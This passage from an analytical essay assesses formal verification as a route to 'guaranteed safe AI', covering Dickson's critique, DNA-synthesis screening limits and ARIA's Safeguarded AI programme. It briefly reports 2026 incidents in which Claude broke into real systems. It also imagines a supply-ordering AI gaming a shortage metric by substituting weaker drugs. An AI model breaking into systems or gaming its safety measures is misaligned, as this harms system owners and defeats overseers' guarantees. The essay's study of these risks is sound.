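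These results support formal verification more than they count against it, because proof removed the kind of error it was meant to remove. The remaining errors were at the boundary between the proof and everything else. But guaranteed safe AI would depend on much more that lies outside the proof. The three distributed systems only needed a correct description of how networks and disks behave, which engineers understand well, and parts of that description were still wrong.

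Developers have found a practical way to deal with the gap between a verified model and production code. Amazon uses Lean for Cedar, a language for rules about who may access what. According to Lean's website, the developers write an executable model and prove security properties of it. To check that the production code matches the model, they rely on testing rather than proof, running both on the same inputs and looking for differences.

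ARIA takes the same precaution. It warns in its call that a specification may be incomplete, that the description of possible attacks may leave some out, and that assumptions about the underlying system may fail, so it pays a separate team to attack whatever the others have proved secure. Even some basic models are missing. ARIA notes that the behaviour of a processor's instructions is typically specified only in prose documents hundreds of pages long, with ambiguities that people discover when two implementations behave differently. If people still lack formal models of many processors, which are built to a human design, we should expect a formal model of a hospital to take longer.

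### Dickson's objection

Andrew Dickson made the strongest case against extending these methods to the physical world in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024). Formal verification deduces guarantees from complete sets of rules about symbols. Dickson argued that physics, chemistry and biology have nothing like a complete set of such rules, and that even if they did, nobody could measure initial conditions accurately enough for a prover to derive strong guarantees. Engineers have known about these limits for decades, and Dickson was puzzled that leading advocates of formal verification for AI safety had mostly dismissed them. Dickson concluded that people should be extremely sceptical of claims that formal verification will provide strong guarantees against major AI threats in the near term.

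Dalrymple and colleagues had anticipated the general objection that the world is too complex to model, and gave three replies.

Their first reply is that a world model can and should include uncertainty about itself, so that the guarantee becomes weaker when the model is less reliable. This is correct, and it means that a guarantee doesn't require a perfect model. But the guarantee can become much weaker. Let p be the upper limit on risk that the verifier has proved, assuming that at least one of the models is adequate, and let δ be the probability that none of them is. The total risk could then be as high as δ + (1 − δ)p. If p is one in a million and δ is one in a thousand, the total is about one in a thousand, and making p smaller has almost no effect. To promise a risk of one in a million, people would have to be practically certain that their models leave out nothing important. A theorem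 prover can't supply that certainty, and it is hard to see what could for a new kind of AI acting in human society.

The reply works better in areas with a long record of how often models fail. Engineers, for example, have some idea of δ for a bridge. Dickson's objection is therefore stronger for the unprecedented threats that motivated both research programmes than for simple engineered systems.

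Their second reply is that an AI able to carry out a catastrophic plan would itself show that accurate models are possible. But such a model might exist only inside the AI, and attack needs less accuracy than defence. An AI whose plan for a catastrophe works one time in ten is extremely dangerous, even though its model of the world is wrong or incomplete in most cases, while a verifier that was right only that often would be useless. The attacker also needs just one plan that works, and can adjust it along the way, whereas a guarantee has to cover every plan the verifier might approve. A dangerous AI would therefore show only that some things can be predicted well, which is not enough to bound the risk of everything.

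The third reply is that every other strategy also relies on assumptions, but less openly. Dalrymple and colleagues add that if nobody can make a model accurate enough to ensure that an AI meets some specification, then ensuring this is presumably impossible by any method.

Explicit assumptions are useful because other people can challenge them. But the assumptions can differ greatly from one method to another. A clinical trial can show that a vaccine seldom harms people without modeling how each molecule behaves in the body. It depends instead on the assumption that the volunteers resemble the people who will get the vaccine later. That assumption is often easier to defend than a model of the body, although a trial can't detect very rare harms. The conclusion about what is impossible is plausible if "ensure" means a guarantee with a very low failure rate. It doesn't follow that a formal model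 is the best way to reduce a risk that nobody can drive that low.

Dickson's argument is thus right about the most ambitious guarantees, at least for now. But it doesn't apply to software that people can specify completely, and it doesn't rule out useful guarantees about machines whose behaviour scientists already know how to predict.

### What a DNA machine should refuse to make

DNA synthesis illustrates both sides of this dispute. Companies make DNA to order, and a customer could try to order part of a dangerous virus or the gene for a toxin. Tegmark and Omohundro wanted synthesis machines to require a proof that each order was safe, but how hard that would be to prove depends on what "safe" means.

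The simplest rule is that the machine must refuse any order containing a run of 50 letters that also appears on a list of dangerous sequences. Programmers could write this specification in an afternoon. The machine's software searches text, much like the programs that people have verified for decades, and the proof needs no biology. If the designers also prevent anyone from bypassing the software, they can offer a real guarantee.

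The rule fails because different DNA can make the same protein. Cells read DNA in groups of three letters, and 61 of these groups stand for the 20 amino acids that make up proteins. With about three choices for each amino acid, about 5 × 10⁴⁷ different DNA sequences can encode a protein of 100 amino acids. Designers can solve this by having the machine translate each order into amino acids before comparing it. This makes the specification a little longer, but it is still exact.

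A more serious problem is that proteins with different amino acid sequences can do the same job. In *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (*Science*, 2025), Wittmann and colleagues used AI to redesign 72 proteins of concern, producing more than 70,000 variants. Existing screening software missed many of them. After its developers improved it, the software caught about 97 per cent of the variants that seemed most likely to still work. The researchers did not make the proteins, so they could only predict which variants would work.

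Nobody can yet write down the specification people want, which is that the machine must not make anything that would seriously harm people. The reason, as Dalrymple and colleagues concede in a footnote, is that even a perfect model of physics would not settle whether a molecule is toxic to humans, since toxicity depends on facts about human cells that physics alone can't supply. They suggest inferring these facts from data, with cautious allowances for uncertainty.

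One could also write a cautious specification that lets the machine make only sequences experts have already found harmless. This would block every redesigned toxin, but also most new vaccines and much ordinary research, so laboratories would have a strong reason to buy a different machine.

Some dangers come from several orders combined. A customer might buy harmless-looking fragments from several companies and join them later, and the machine can still meet its own specification when this happens. A guarantee against that would need a model of the customers and the market, or at least a way for companies to share their records.

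Exact matching against a list therefore becomes available first, and it can be fully verified. Matching against predicted function comes next. Its error rate can be measured, but it cannot be proved correct. A check for harm to people comes last, since it has neither a specification nor a model. The first two checks are still useful, because a criminal who has to redesign a toxin needs more skill than one who can order it.

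### Specifications for general-purpose AI

A chatbot has no equivalent of the 50-letter rule. Dalrymple and colleagues consider the requirement that it never give harmful advice. Whether advice does harm depends on many facts about the world and the person who takes it, so the specification would need a very detailed model. Forbidding advice that the chatbot believes to be harmful would instead require extracting beliefs from a network that nobody can read, which is the kind of understanding the approach was meant to do without. People also disagree about what counts as harm.

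One proposed compromise is to write a specification in logic but use trained networks to determine when its terms apply, for example whether a camera image contains a person. This makes many more specifications possible, but what a proof guarantees about people then depends on how accurately the network recognizes them.

In an online discussion of the paper, Dalrymple claimed less than the phrase "guaranteed safe" suggests. Dalrymple thought a safe specification for very capable general-purpose chatbots might have to wait until the whole problem of giving AI the right values is solved. Dalrymple saw more promise in ambitious but restricted jobs, such as installing solar panels with robots that don't hurt animals and that talk to people only from a highly structured script. Dalrymple expected the most likely failure to be an AI that can prove so little that it does nothing.

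This is a large concession about the scope of the method. Most people now use AI through general-purpose assistants, and the proposal offers them nothing directly. Narrower products would have to replace some of those assistants and be useful enough for people to accept the change.

### What ARIA's programme has produced

ARIA's £59 million Safeguarded AI programme is the largest practical test of these ideas so far. It began in mid-2024, and Ammann expects it to finish at the end of 2027.

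ARIA began the programme by funding 22 theory projects to develop languages in which people, and later AI systems, could write world models, specifications, neural controllers and proof certificates. It wanted the teams to produce a single definition of these languages, about as long as a dissertation. The aim was to combine kinds of model that mathematicians usually treat separately, such as models of computer programs, which run in steps, and models of chemical processes, which change continuously. Ammann compares this ambition to Edgar Codd's 1970 relational model, which became the basis for a generation of databases. By September 2026, ARIA's *Funded projects* showed that at least seven of the projects had closed, including Vanessa Kosoy's.

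ARIA set aside a further £14.2 million to turn the theory into usable software, according to Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA* (2025). This work includes a system that many AI agents can use at once to store models and proofs, and the tools that Ammann wants for inspecting specifications.

The machine learning strand ended at the proposal stage. ARIA paid up to five teams to spend three and a half months on full proposals, then cancelled the competition. Dalrymple told ARIA that, more likely than not, none of the teams would have won anyway.

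The strand on applications came closest to testing whether models and specifications can be had outside computing. The University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025) reported that nine teams would work on quantitative guarantees for safety-critical uses. One team in the programme, SAILS, studied the supply of medicines. It interviewed more than 80 people in the industry, built a library and mathematical models of their processes, and identified the most promising uses for guaranteed AI. ARIA writes that the team is now working with industrial partners to build and test products. This is sensible groundwork but not yet a guarantee, and the number of interviews suggests how much human effort a model takes even in a limited field. ARIA let the existing projects finish when it dropped the planned second phase.

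The call for cybersecurity projects offered £20 million, and ARIA eventually backed eight projects with £22 million. Their targets range from software that contains AI agents to code running on millions of Android devices. Under the call's timetable, work started on 1 September 2026 in eight-week cycles. A team builds and verifies a component for six weeks, independent attackers spend a week trying to break it, and in the last week the team studies the attackers' report and picks its next target.

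ARIA chose a field where the model is unusually easy to get. It argues in its call that an attack made purely by sending data to a computer has to exploit behaviour that the code's designers did not intend. If engineers can specify the intended behaviour and prove that the code keeps to it, the attacker has nothing to exploit. But the call excludes attacks that trick employees, corrupt suppliers, exploit wrongly configured systems or read secrets from physical effects such as timing. ARIA estimates that purely digital attacks account for 30 to 40 per cent of the cost of cyberattacks. Even complete success would therefore leave most of that cost, though defenders could then concentrate on the remaining attacks. The 2026 incidents in which Claude broke into real systems began with a configuration error, so the proof would not have covered them either.

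By December 2026, ARIA had models, tools in development and newly funded projects, but no AI system that controlled something in the physical world under a quantitative safety guarantee. ARIA changed course before anyone had tried the original plan in full, so this outcome doesn't refute the plan. The direction of the change is still informative. As soon as AI made proofs easier to produce, the programme moved towards the field where proof had been the main obstacle, and away from those where people would also have had to model patients, markets or the weather.

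The revised programme also still faces the problem of trusting AI. The call says that using AI for speed does not require trusting it, which is true of proofs. In her thesis for the programme, Ammann leaves open the harder question of how much AI can help with formal methods as a whole. That depends on how aligned and reliable the AI is, and she doesn't assume that the most capable models will stay reasonably steerable through 2030.

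### A result that would count

A verified firewall or operating system would be valuable, but it would mostly confirm, with less effort, what seL4 has already shown. To answer the form of Dewey's objection that matters here, researchers would need a guarantee for an AI whose effects depend on people and physical processes.

The supply of medicines would be a good candidate. Suppose an AI decides what a hundred hospitals order, and its developers guarantee that each hospital's chance of running out of any given one of 50 essential drugs is below one in a thousand per month. Over a year there are 60,000 combinations of hospital, drug and month, so the guarantee implies fewer than 60 shortages on average. If there were 600, that would be strong evidence that the model was wrong.

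A year with few shortages wouldn't prove much, because shortages tend to cluster. One factory fire could cause hundreds of them, and the model might have left out factory fires. The test should run for several years and include disruptions that the developers did not know about when they wrote the model. The attackers should be free to challenge the model and the specification as well as the code. They might ask whether the AI keeps the number of recorded shortages down by replacing a drug with one that works less well.

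People outside the project would have to audit the model and agree in advance on what would count as a failure. The AI would also have to order medicines about as well as one without a guarantee, or hospitals wouldn't use it. The developers should then repeat the work in a second field to see how much of the first model they can reuse. Guaranteed safe AI will remain a collection of specialised products if each new field takes another 80 interviews and several years of modelling. But if the second model takes a tenth of the effort and predicts just as well, there would be good reason to think the method can spread.
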